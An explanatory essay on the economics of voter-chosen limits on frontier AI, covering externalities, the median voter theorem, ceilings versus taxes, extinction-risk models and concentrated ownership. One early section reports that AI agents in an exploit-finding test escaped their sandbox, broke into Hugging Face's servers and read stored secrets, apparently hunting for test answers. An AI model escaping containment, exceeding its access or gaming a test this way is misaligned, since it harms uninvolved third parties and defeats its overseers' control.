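# How voters would limit frontier AI, and how a concentrated industry changes the answer

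## What does it mean for voters to limit frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from drafting a contract to writing software, whereas earlier systems each did one job. Only a few firms build frontier models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and a few others in China. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced systems". This definition is relative, so the models it covers keep changing. A law that sets a fixed numerical threshold will, after a few years, cover many models that are no longer considered frontier.

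Governments have started to regulate these models. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Voters shape such laws mostly by electing the people who write and enforce them, and occasionally through a referendum. Economists have a general reason to doubt that a majority will choose the best limit. The profits from frontier AI go to some people and the harms can fall on others, but each person has one vote, regardless of how much they stand to gain or lose.

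### A harm that fell on a third party

An external cost, or externality, is uncompensated harm that an activity does to people other than those who carry it out. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote about factory smoke in 1920. The factory's owner pays for coal and wages but not for the smoke the neighbours put up with, so the factory produces more than it would if the owner had to pay for the smoke too.

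A clear case involving frontier AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent is an AI system that carries out long chains of actions on a computer by itself. The agents escaped the test's sandbox, a computing environment that should have no way out, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were active inside its systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

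Hugging Face had no part in the test. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then fixed the security flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and advised users to replace their access tokens. It found no tampering with its public models, and the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

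OpenAI also bore costs itself. The agents read 956 stored secrets in its internal systems, and experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated the computing bill for the investigation at $4 million to $15 million. These are not external costs, because they fell on the company that ran the test. OpenAI had every reason to weigh them when deciding how carefully to test, and less reason to weigh Hugging Face's costs. It still had some reason to consider Hugging Face's, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and Fortune (2026) expected its handling of the affair to affect the opening price.

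The cost would also have stopped being external if OpenAI had compensated Hugging Face for the whole loss. The break-in would have been just as disruptive, but OpenAI would have borne the cost. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for computing power and for detailed records of what the agents had done, but not for damages. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when TechSpot wrote about them.

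In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is an elected official, calls the company's conduct a public nuisance, which in California law means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and internet users outweighs any benefit to society. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from such testing. His case is very nearly Pigou's argument in legal form. OpenAI replies, in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. That reply has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta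 have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing. The state has yet to prove its claims in court.

Most external costs of AI are less dramatic. Faivre and Cen mention an Ohio utility that told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. They also list lost jobs, misinformation and, at the extreme, catastrophic risk.

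### Rule, quota and tax

The limits under debate run from safety standards to an outright ban. *Regulation versus taxation* (Alesina and Passarelli, 2014) models three ways to limit a harmful activity. A rule sets an upper limit on the activity, a quota forces everyone to cut it by the same proportion, and a tax charges for it. The model predicts that majorities can go too far in limiting an activity when only a few people carry it on.

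A cap, a quota and a tax spread the burden differently. Suppose three developers use 100, 60 and 20 units of computing to train their models. A cap of 50 on each reduces the total from 180 to 120 and doesn't affect the smallest developer. A quota that makes each developer cut its use by a third also brings the total to 120, but the smallest has to go from 20 to about 13. Under a tax, each developer decides how much to use. Those that earn the most from a unit of computing pay the tax and continue, and the others use less.

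| Limit | What it does | Nearest instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Obliges developers to take set precautions, such as testing for dangerous abilities | Rule (a ceiling on risk), with some of the effects of a tax |
| Pre-release review | Keeps a model off the market until a regulator or outside tester clears it | Rule, on release |
| Ceiling on training | Forbids training runs above a set amount of computing | Rule |
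| Pause | Stops new training above the present level for a time | Rule, with an end date |
| Ban | Stops the activity altogether | Rule, with the ceiling at zero |
| Tax | Charges developers for each unit of computing, electricity or use | Tax |

None of the six is a quota. An order to every developer to cut its training by a fifth would be one.

Safety standards are hard to classify as a limit because they make each unit of AI more expensive without capping how much a firm may produce. After the break-in, OpenAI introduced new security controls that it said would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training, Fortune reported. OpenAI did this voluntarily, but a law requiring the same of every developer would work rather like a tax on those parts of training, except that the government would collect no money.

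Even a strict pre-release review would have come too late to prevent the break-in, which happened during testing. The main model involved was an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Voters who want to prevent that sort of harm would need a limit on training or testing.

Lawyers also use "rule" to mean a specific requirement, as opposed to a broad principle. Schuett and colleagues give "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle. Because the risks are poorly understood and change fast, they recommend that governments start with principles and move towards specific requirements later. The drawback for voters is that a principle contains no number, so a majority that approves one leaves the actual strictness to the regulator.

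Faivre and Cen note the standard objection that a tax puts a price on harm without forbidding it, so a firm can treat the tax as a fee and carry on while that remains profitable. Several of the taxes under discussion in 2026 would not limit frontier AI much anyway. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time levy on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public wealth fund. This would take wealth from the owners but would not change the cost of the next training run. Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity use is closer to a limit, since a developer that computes more pays more.

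### How a majority picks a point on a scale

Suppose five people vote to choose how much frontier training to allow, on a scale from 0 (a ban) to 10 (no limit). Ana's favourite point is 1, Ben's is 3, Chloe's is 4, Dev's is 7 and Erik's is 10.

Suppose also that their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one favourite point and likes options less and less as they get farther from it on either side. Ana, who wants 1, prefers 4 to 7, while Erik prefers 7 to 4.

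Chloe is the median voter, because half of the other voters prefer a limit on each side of hers. In a vote between her limit of 4 and a limit of 7, Ana, Ben and Chloe outvote Dev and Erik. In a vote between 4 and 3, Chloe, Dev and Erik outvote Ana and Ben. Her limit beats every other rival for the same reason. If the rival is above 4, everyone whose peak is at 4 or below votes against it, and they are a majority. If it is below 4, everyone whose peak is at 4 or above votes against it, and they are also a majority. An option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. In 1948, the Scottish economist Duncan Black proved that when voters have single-peaked preferences on one scale, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Economists call this the median voter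 theorem.

Voters' preferences over AI limits may not be single-peaked. Suppose one voter ranks a ban first, then a ceiling, then no limit. A second ranks a ceiling first, then no limit, then a ban. A third ranks no limit first, then a ban, then a ceiling, because they think a ceiling would let rivals abroad take the lead while the danger remained. A ban then beats a ceiling by two votes to one, a ceiling beats no limit by two to one, and no limit beats a ban by two to one. There is no Condorcet winner, and the result depends on the order of the votes.

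The theorem also assumes a simple majority and a vote on one issue at a time, but elections bundle AI with taxes, wars and every other issue. Faivre and Cen point out that in the US Congress, tax bills can pass with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other bills often need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster. A ceiling on training that the median senator favours could therefore fail where a tax of similar strength would pass.

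### Too strict or too loose, compared with what?

The benchmark is the social optimum, the limit that maximises everyone's total gains minus their total losses. A limit is too strict if it allows less of the activity than this and too loose if it allows more. In Pigou's terms, at the optimum one more unit of the activity would do as much harm as good. A tax equal to the external harm of that last unit would bring firms to this point.

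Black's theorem does not guarantee that the median voter's favourite limit is the social optimum. Suppose each of the five voters suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance between the limit and his or her favourite point. At 4, the Condorcet winner, the losses of Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Erik are 9, 1, 0, 9 and 36, a total of 55. The total is lowest at 5, where it is 50, so the majority's choice is a little too strict.

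The gap between the vote and the social optimum depends on how much each person has at stake. If Erik's losses are four times as large because he owns shares in a developer, the optimum rises to about 6.9. If Ana's are four times as large instead, because the agents break into her business, it drops to 3.5 and the same vote is too loose. The five choose 4 in both cases because their votes count equally no matter how much each of them cares.

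The sum also includes people who have no vote. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. If that is true, Australians bore some of the harm from testing that they cannot vote on.

This sum is much harder to estimate than to define. Faivre and Cen, writing about ordinary harms, warn that the external cost of an activity is often difficult to estimate. When the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened, anyone who calls a limit too strict or too loose is relying partly on a guess about how likely that catastrophe is.

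### Three meanings of "concentrated"

People call an industry concentrated for different reasons. It may have few producers, as frontier AI does. It may have few owners, who take most of the profit. Faivre and Cen name founders, shareholders and investors as likely winners from new technology, and Fortune expected OpenAI's share sale to bring its employees and executives millions or even billions of dollars. Or its firms may have market power, the ability to keep prices above what competition would allow.

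Having few firms, market power and concentrated ownership do not always go together. If only two airlines fly a route and they are in a price war, neither has much market power. A company may dominate its market while the pension funds of half the country hold its shares, so many voters lose some profit when the limit tightens. If a few founders and investors hold the shares, the typical voter loses no profit, though she may still lose a product she likes or a lower price.

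Concentrated ownership therefore gives the owners little influence through voting but a strong reason to spend money on politics. A limit of 4 would still win whether Erik stood to lose a thousand dollars from a strict limit or a billion. But a person with a billion dollars at stake has good reason to spend some of it lobbying the officials who write the limit, or persuading Chloe, whose vote decides, that 4 is too low. Ana and Ben each have far less at stake, so they have far less reason to spend money opposing those efforts.

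## How strict a limit does a majority choose when costs fall on others?

Ana's favourite point on the scale was 1 and Erik's was 10. Alesina and Passarelli explain where such differences come from. A voter's favourite limit depends on how much the activity harms her and how much of it she would have to give up herself. One can use these two quantities to calculate whether the majority's limit is too strict or too lax, and by how much.

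### Where a voter's favourite limit comes from

Each person in the model has a type, t, between 0 and 1. This is the amount of the activity they would choose if nothing limited it, such as a factory's most profitable output or the number of cigarettes a smoker likes to smoke. The amount they actually do is x.

Doing less than t has an adjustment cost, c(t − x), which is convex, meaning it rises faster as the gap widens. A heavy smoker hardly misses the first cigarette cut from the day but suffers a lot from giving up the last. The activity also does damage, d(x), which spreads evenly over the whole population. Each person is too small a part of society to notice the effect of their own restraint, so without a limit everyone does exactly t.

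Now suppose voters choose a ceiling r on the activity. People whose type is below r, a share F(r) of the population, carry on as before. The others, a share 1 − F(r), cut back to r.

Lowering the ceiling slightly has two effects on a voter. Everyone at the ceiling does a little less damage, which spares her (1 − F(r))·d′(r), where d′(r) is the damage from the last unit of activity at r. If her own type is above the ceiling, she also has to give up a little more herself, which costs her c′(t − r). Her favourite ceiling is the one at which the two are equal. For the median voter, whose type is m, this means:

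(1 − F(r))·d′(r) = c′(m − r)

People with higher types want higher ceilings. If types are spread smoothly enough, each voter also has a single favourite ceiling, so Black's theorem applies and the median voter's ceiling wins. Anyone who does the activity wants a ceiling somewhat below their own type, because the first small cut does them almost no harm and the same ceiling forces everyone above it to cut back too.

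Economists imagine a social planner, an official who would always choose the social optimum. The benefit of a slightly lower ceiling is the same for the planner as for the median voter, because everyone suffers the same damage. But the planner counts everybody's costs, including the zeros of the people below the ceiling:

(1 − F(r))·d′(r) = the average of c′(t − r) over the whole population

The median voter judges the benefits of one more cut correctly but considers only her own costs. From society's point of view, the majority's ceiling is therefore too strict if the cut would cost her less than it would cost the average person, and too lenient if it would cost her more.

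### Ninety light users and ten heavy ones

Suppose that in a society of 100 people, 90 have a type of 0.1 and 10 have a type of 1. The damage is 0.25x² and the adjustment cost is 0.5(t − x)². These numbers are invented, but they show how large the error can be.

The median voter is a light user. A ceiling above 0.1 doesn't restrict her, so she wants it lowered to 0.1 or below. Below 0.1 the ceiling binds on everyone, so 1 − F(r) equals 1. The damage from the last unit is 0.5r, and her own loss from cutting further is 0.1 − r. These are equal when r is about 0.067.

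At the planner's ceiling, only the ten heavy users, a tenth of the population, have to cut. A slightly lower ceiling therefore has a benefit of 0.1 × 0.5r and an average cost of 0.1 × (1 − r). These are equal when r is about 0.67, ten times as high as the majority's choice.

| Limit | Loss to each light user | Loss to each heavy user | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
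| Planner's ceiling (0.67) | 0.013 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| Majority's ceiling (0.067) | 0.002 | 0.437 | 0.045 |

The majority's rule is worse for society than no rule. Compared with the planner's ceiling, it makes each of the 90 light users better off by about 0.012 and each of the 10 heavy users worse off by about 0.37. The losses total about 3.7 and the gains only about 1.1, but the majority's rule still wins the vote 90 to 10.

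A majority can also choose a limit that is too lenient, but this error is much smaller. If 90 people have a type of 1 and 10 have a type of 0.1, the majority picks a ceiling of about 0.69, while the planner's is still 0.67. The heavy users in the majority have to obey their own limit, so what each gives up is close to the average. Their ceiling is slightly too lenient only because they ignore the ten people who would give up nothing.

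A voter whose type is zero gives up nothing under any ceiling, so she wants a ban however little harm the activity does. Hardly anyone trains frontier AI, so if training is the activity being limited and voters lose nothing when it stops, the voting model predicts a ban. Most voters would lose something, though, such as a product they use or a cheaper service. For frontier AI, a voter's type therefore has to represent everything she would lose as the limit tightens, which depends on how owners and users share the gains.

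### Why the kind of limit matters

Unlike a ceiling, a tax of τ on each unit of the activity leads everyone who stays in the activity to cut back by the same amount. They all have the same cost function, and each cuts back until giving up one more unit would cost τ. In Alesina and Passarelli's basic version, the government returns the revenue to everyone in equal shares, so people who do more than the average pay more than they get back, and people who do less get back more than they pay.

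The median voter then has the same adjustment cost as the average person. Her interests differ from the planner's only because of her net payment to the government, which depends on how her type compares with the mean. If the median type equals the mean, the majority chooses the best possible tax. If the median is below the mean, the tax is too high, and if it is above the mean, the tax is too low.

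By contrast, the majority can choose too strict a ceiling even when the median type equals the mean, since only people above the ceiling have to cut. A quota lies between the two, because heavy users give up more than light users but light users must cut too. With a quota, the majority chooses correctly if the median type equals the mean and the adjustment cost is linear, meaning that each further cut costs the same as the last. If the median type equals the mean but the cost is convex, so that each further cut costs more than the last, the majority chooses too large a cut.

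Ceilings are therefore the most likely to end up too strict, and taxes the least likely. Alesina and Passarelli then let voters choose the kind of limit before they choose its level. If damage rises steeply enough with the activity, a majority of light users picks a ceiling and a majority of heavy users picks a tax. A majority picks quotas only when damage rises less steeply and the median voter is a moderate user. They find this puzzling because governments often use quotas, for example in the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

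A majority may choose both the wrong policy and the wrong level for it, which has been called a "double distortion". When a minority causes the harm, the majority may choose a ceiling where the planner would choose a tax, and the ceiling is stricter than the best ceiling. When the majority causes the harm, it may choose a tax where the planner would choose a ceiling, and the tax is too low.

The condition that damage must be steep enough is important, and the society of 90 light users and 10 heavy ones doesn't meet it. Suppose the government there offers a tax and returns the revenue equally. The light users would vote for a tax of 0.6, compared with the planner's tax of about 0.33. They would stop the activity to avoid the tax, which would make each of them 0.005 worse off, and the remaining damage would take away another 0.004. But each would receive a refund of 0.024, leaving them 0.015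 better off than in a world with no damage and no limit. Under their favourite ceiling, each would lose 0.002, so they would choose the tax.

That tax would be too high, but it would do less harm than the ceiling. The average loss is about 0.027, roughly the same as with no limit, compared with 0.045 under the majority's ceiling. Now suppose the government spends the revenue on things the light users don't value. The best they can do with a tax is then a loss of 0.005 each, and they go back to the ceiling. The prediction that majorities prefer ceilings to taxes therefore depends on what happens to the money. (Alesina and Passarelli assume that nobody stops the activity completely because of the tax, so this example is outside their formal result.)

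### Smokers and drivers

Alesina and Passarelli illustrate the model with smoking. Rules against it became very strict as the number of smokers fell, which one would expect if non-smokers increasingly outnumbered smokers. The timing fits other explanations too. Evidence that second-hand smoke harms bystanders accumulated over the same decades, which would justify stricter rules whoever was voting. Strict rules also persuade some people to quit, so they may have caused part of the decline in smoking.

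Their main example of a majority that limits itself too little is the low American tax on petrol. They cite a 2005 estimate by Ian Parry and Kenneth Small that the best tax would be $1.01 a gallon, more than twice the rate at the time. But Parry and Small also found that Britain's petrol tax was above the best level. Most British households own a car too, so a model in which drivers vote for low petrol taxes explains the American tax but not the British one.

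American opinion also fits poorly with the theory's account of which instrument voters prefer. Drivers are a majority, so they should prefer a lenient tax to a rule. *Smart Taxes* reports a 2007 Wall Street Journal poll in which 73% of respondents called it important to raise fuel-efficiency standards for all vehicles and only 5% supported a tax on driving. An efficiency standard differs somewhat from a ceiling on driving, and its cost is hidden in the price of a new car. Still, the poll suggests that voters may dislike taxes for reasons the model leaves out.

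Industrial pollution fits the theory better. Governments tend to set emission standards rather than taxes where the polluters are a few kinds of plant, such as power stations and steel and cement works. Alesina and Passarelli chose all of these examples to illustrate the theory. A real test would compare the limit that voters chose with a measured optimum and with the share of the population that had to cut back, and none of these examples includes that comparison.

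### Do the regulated prefer rules too?

In Alesina and Passarelli's model, the demand for a ceiling comes from people it hardly affects. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of public choice (the study of politics with the tools of economics), had given a very different explanation in 1975 for why governments prefer direct controls to taxes. As Yohe summarises it in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, the people and firms facing regulation prefer direct controls themselves and have the means to press politicians for them.

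Both theories predict many rules and few taxes, so the existence of a rule doesn't support one theory over the other. Their predictions should differ on how strict the rules are. Controls that an industry asked for would probably not constrain it much, whereas a ceiling that light users imposed on heavy users would hurt the heavy users.

Buchanan and Tullock also considered two consumers who harm each other by using the same good and must choose between a tax and a direct limit. Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, found a mistake in this analysis. A numerical example shows the mistake.

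Ines and Karl each use 10 units. Ines can manage with less fairly easily. The first unit she gives up costs her next to nothing, and the cost of giving up a further unit rises by $1 with each unit. Karl's rises by $3. With a tax of $6 a unit, Ines cuts back to 4 units and Karl to 8, a total of 12. A limit of 6 units each would give the same total. (They both started at 10, so this limit is both a ceiling of 6 and a quota that cuts everyone's use by 40%.)

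The tax raises $72, and each of them gets half of it back. After counting the units given up, the tax paid and the refund, Ines is $6 worse off than before and Karl is $18 worse off. With equal limits they would be $8 and $24 worse off, so both prefer the tax. Equal limits force Karl to give up units that are worth much more to him than the last units Ines keeps are worth to her.

Buchanan and Tullock claimed that one of the two might prefer equal limits to the tax. Main and Baird showed that this cannot happen if people value the returned revenue at its full amount. The two do disagree if the government sets each person's limit at what he or she would do under the tax. With limits of 4 and 8 units, Karl would lose only $6 and prefer the limits, while Ines would lose $18 and prefer the tax.

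Main and Baird think equal limits are popular because people value the government's use of the revenue at less than they paid. In the example, Ines and Karl both switch to equal limits if a dollar of revenue is worth less than about 83 cents to them. The 90 light users' choice between a ceiling and a tax also depended on how much they valued the revenue. A majority that doesn't trust the government to spend tax revenue well has a reason to vote for a rule even if it doesn't want to burden a minority.

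### When the same vote gives the best result

Voting can also correct an externality. Centre College's *The Efficient Voter Rule* describes a result that David Anderson published in 2020. If a problem harms everyone equally and eliminating it would cost everyone the same amount, a vote on whether to eliminate it gives the efficient answer, regardless of how much each person contributed to the problem.

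In one example, a village has 100 households. Renting a solar panel costs a household $400 a year, net of the energy it provides, and each panel prevents $600 of pollution damage, spread evenly over the village. A household that rents a panel alone pays $400 and gains $6, so nobody does. A law that made everyone rent a panel would cost each household $400 and save it 100 times $6, or $600, so everyone would vote for the law, and it would be worth having. If each panel prevented only $300 of damage, the law would cost each household more than it saved, and everyone would rightly vote against it.

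The result depends on every household facing the same cost. Suppose instead that 90 of the households already have panels, so the law would affect only the other 10, and that each panel prevents $300 of damage. The 10 new panels would save every household $30 and cost the 90 nothing, so the law passes. As in Alesina and Passarelli, the majority has chosen a limit that costs more in total ($4,000) than it brings in benefits ($3,000), because the costs fall on others.

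Anderson's result also requires fully informed voters, and it applies to a yes-or-no decision, not the choice of a level. Under those conditions, a majority has little reason to misjudge a proposed limit on AI if it would burden all voters about equally, which makes equal burden a useful check. A levy on every household's electricity to pay for safety research might come close to meeting it. A ceiling on training runs probably wouldn't, since a developer's owners have more to lose than most people.

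### What changes as the harm grows

In the cases so far, the majority's limit has been too strict because the harm was modest and the heavy users' losses were large. As the harm grows, stricter limits become better for society too, and if it is large enough, the planner also chooses a ban.

The 90 light users and 10 heavy users can show where that point is if we change the damage function. With damage of 0.25x², the first small amount of activity does almost no harm, so nobody wants to cut activity to exactly zero. We now assume that each unit of activity does the same harm, h, whoever does it, and keep the adjustment costs the same.

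| Harm per unit (h) | Light users' choice, which wins | Planner's choice | Heavy users' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Ceiling of 0.05 | Ceiling of 0.95 | Ceiling of 0.995 |
| 0.2 | Ban | Ceiling of 0.8 | Ceiling of 0.98 |
| 0.5 | Ban | Ban | Ceiling of 0.95 |
| 3 | Ban | Ban | Ban |

A light user loses 0.1 per unit when she gives up the last bit of her activity, so she wants a ban once h reaches 0.1. The planner also counts the heavy users' losses. A ban causes an average loss of 0.0545 per person, mostly from what the ten heavy users give up. Under the planner's best ceiling, 1 − h, the average loss is 0.19h − 0.05h². That exceeds the loss from a ban once h passes about 0.31, so the planner prefers a ban from then on. Heavy users would vote for a ban only once h passes about 2.8.

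The majority and the planner therefore disagree about a ban only when h is between 0.1 and 0.31. For most of that range, up to about 0.29, a ban is worse for society than no limit. Above 0.31, a ban is the best limit, even though the majority still votes for it for selfish reasons. Whether voters who want to ban frontier AI are being too strict depends on how much harm they are trying to prevent, so showing that the costs fall on a minority is not enough to settle the question.

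### How much risk of extinction would a voter accept?

The worst harm under discussion is that an advanced AI system could kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much of this risk would be worth taking for economic growth. His model has no voting, but everyone in it is identical, so a vote would be unanimous and would match the planner's choice. The model also meets Anderson's two conditions, since extinction harms everyone equally and everyone gains the same from growth.

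In the simplest version, people decide how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. While the AI runs, consumption grows at a yearly rate g and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk δ. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

Running the AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth outweighs the extra risk. To compare them, Jones uses the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so this ratio, which he calls v, is about 6. People should stop when v reaches g/δ, the ratio of the extra growth to the extra risk.

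If g is 10% a year and δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10. Since v is 6 today, people should start the AI. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them compared with another percentage point of consumption, and they should stop the AI when v reaches 10. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so they should never start. Everyone in the model wants a ban if the risk is above 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year.

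When the risk is below that line, how long people would run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume.

With δ at 1% and γ at 1, people would run the AI for 40 years, raising their consumption 55-fold and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they would stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. With γ at 3, they would stop after 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2%. Jones says he made up the values of δ, so his results show which assumptions matter but don't estimate the actual risk.

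Jones notes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on a much higher standard of living. We can apply his formula, with γ set to 2, to three voters who consume half the American average, the average and twice the average. Their values of v are 2.5, 6 and 13. If AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year, the poorest voter would accept an annual risk of up to 4%, the middle one up to 1.7% and the richest up to 0.8%.

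The middle voter decides, so the majority refuses to start the AI if the risk is above 1.7%. A planner who adds up the three people's well-being would accept a risk of up to 2%, because the poorest voter gains so much from growth. The majority is therefore a little too strict when the risk is between 1.7% and 2%. Above 2%, the majority and the planner both want a ban, and only the poorest voter disagrees, until the risk reaches 4%. The calculation assumes that she gets her full share of the growth. If most of it went to the owners of AI companies instead, she would have much less reason to accept the risk.

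### Growth, longer lives and one large gamble

In Jones's second version, society either adopts the AI and faces the whole risk of extinction at once, or continues with 2% growth. He calculates the highest risk worth taking for each of two rewards, 10% growth and an immediate "singularity" in which consumption becomes infinite. He also considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

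| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Each figure is also the point at which a voter with those preferences would start to support a ban. When γ is 2 or 3, that point is nearly the same with infinite wealth as with 10% growth, because well-being has an upper limit. Longer lives change it a great deal because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so a person can trade one chance of dying against another.

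At the level of risk AI researchers report, two voters who agree about the danger could still vote on opposite sides because they expect different benefits. A survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, cited in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), asked more than 2,500 researchers, and their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. A voter with γ at 2 who believes the 10% figure should want a ban if she expects AI to bring only economic growth, even infinite growth. If she also expects it to double her life expectancy, she should want to go ahead.

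Jones also points out a reason for more caution than these figures imply. In his model, a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse than that, and they would support a ban at a lower risk.

Investment in safety may reduce the danger, and Jones observes that it may be best to delay the AI while the risk can still be lowered. This would be an argument for a pause rather than a permanent ban or development at full speed.

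In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will develop the AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of average GDP per head. The best level of spending also depends on how well it reduces the risk. In his main calculation, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which spending could remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, without counting any benefit to future generations.

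The parameters are very uncertain, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in about a third, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

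These figures support strict safety requirements at levels of risk well below those that would justify a ban. They don't show that voters would choose the right requirements, because the calculation uses one representative person who both pays for safety and benefits from it. It doesn't cover the case where one group votes for precautions and another pays for them. Jones does say that the AI laboratories' decisions have "huge externalities", and he asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

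Jones's most recent work, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), makes fast growth look less certain, at least for some time. It argues that an economy is like a chain with weak links. Computers have become enormously faster since the 1970s, but people still have to decide what to compute, so productivity has risen far less. AI could likewise automate many tasks and add little to total output until it can do nearly all the rest. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, even though he expects its abilities to keep improving very rapidly.

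The harms may come before the weak links are fixed, because someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link. Jones gives the example of using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If the risks come early and most of the growth comes late, a strict limit sacrifices less growth in the meantime and prevents more harm. In his simple model, if AI brought 10% growth a year, the average American would want a ban once the annual risk of extinction reached about 1.7%. If it brought 3%, that threshold would fall to 0.5%.

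## What changes when a few firms and owners hold the industry?

In Jones's calculations, everyone gets the same growth from AI. If a few owners take much of that growth, the typical voter wants a different limit. The number of firms also matters, because firms that race each other may take more risks, so the same technology could do more harm with five developers than with one.

### A hundred people and one technology

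In a simple example, a society of 100 people chooses how far to develop AI, on a scale x from 0 (a ban) to 1 (no limit). The total benefit is 200x − 100x², so each step adds less than the one before. The total harm is 80x and falls equally on everyone. These numbers are invented for illustration.

The net value is 120x − 100x². It peaks at 36 when x = 0.6, so 0.6 is the social optimum. With no limit, the net value is 20.

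Now suppose a few owners take a share s of the benefit and all 100 people split the rest equally. A person who owns nothing gets (1 − s)(2x − x²) and suffers harm of 0.8x. A little more development is worth (1 − s)(2 − 2x) per unit to her and costs her 0.8. The two are equal at her favourite level:

x = 1 − 0.4/(1 − s)

All the non-owners want this level, and they are the majority, so it wins.

| Owners' share (s) | Level the majority chooses | Net value to society | What the owners take |
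|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 35 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 33 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 29 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 0 (a ban) | 0 | 0 |

When owners take 20% of the benefit, society loses only 1 out of a possible 36 from the vote, but the loss grows quickly as their share rises. At 50%, the majority's limit is as bad as having no limit, and at 60%, voters ban a technology that could have been worth 36. As in Alesina and Passarelli's model, the majority weighs the harm correctly but ignores what a minority loses from the limit.

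Suppose five owners take half of the benefit. Each would prefer a level of about 0.96. Raising the level from 0.2 to 0.6 would make the five better off by 23.6 in total and the other 95 worse off by 7.6. The owners could compensate the others in full and still keep two-thirds of their gain. But the 95 have no reason to vote for the higher level unless they trust the owners to pay.

As with the light and heavy users, the majority is right to want a ban if the harm is large enough. Ownership also matters less when the harm is small. If the total harm were 20x, the optimum would be 0.9, and a majority facing a 50% owners' share would choose 0.8, which is almost as good.

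The example also assumes a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If an extra dollar means less to a billionaire than to the typical voter, the social optimum moves closer to what the majority wants, and the vote is less of a mistake than it appears in the table.

### Who owns the laboratories?

*Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) lists OpenAI's largest holders as Microsoft, with 27%, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, with 26%. A charity's stake gives the typical voter a reason to want more AI only if some of the money reaches her. The foundation's shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held.

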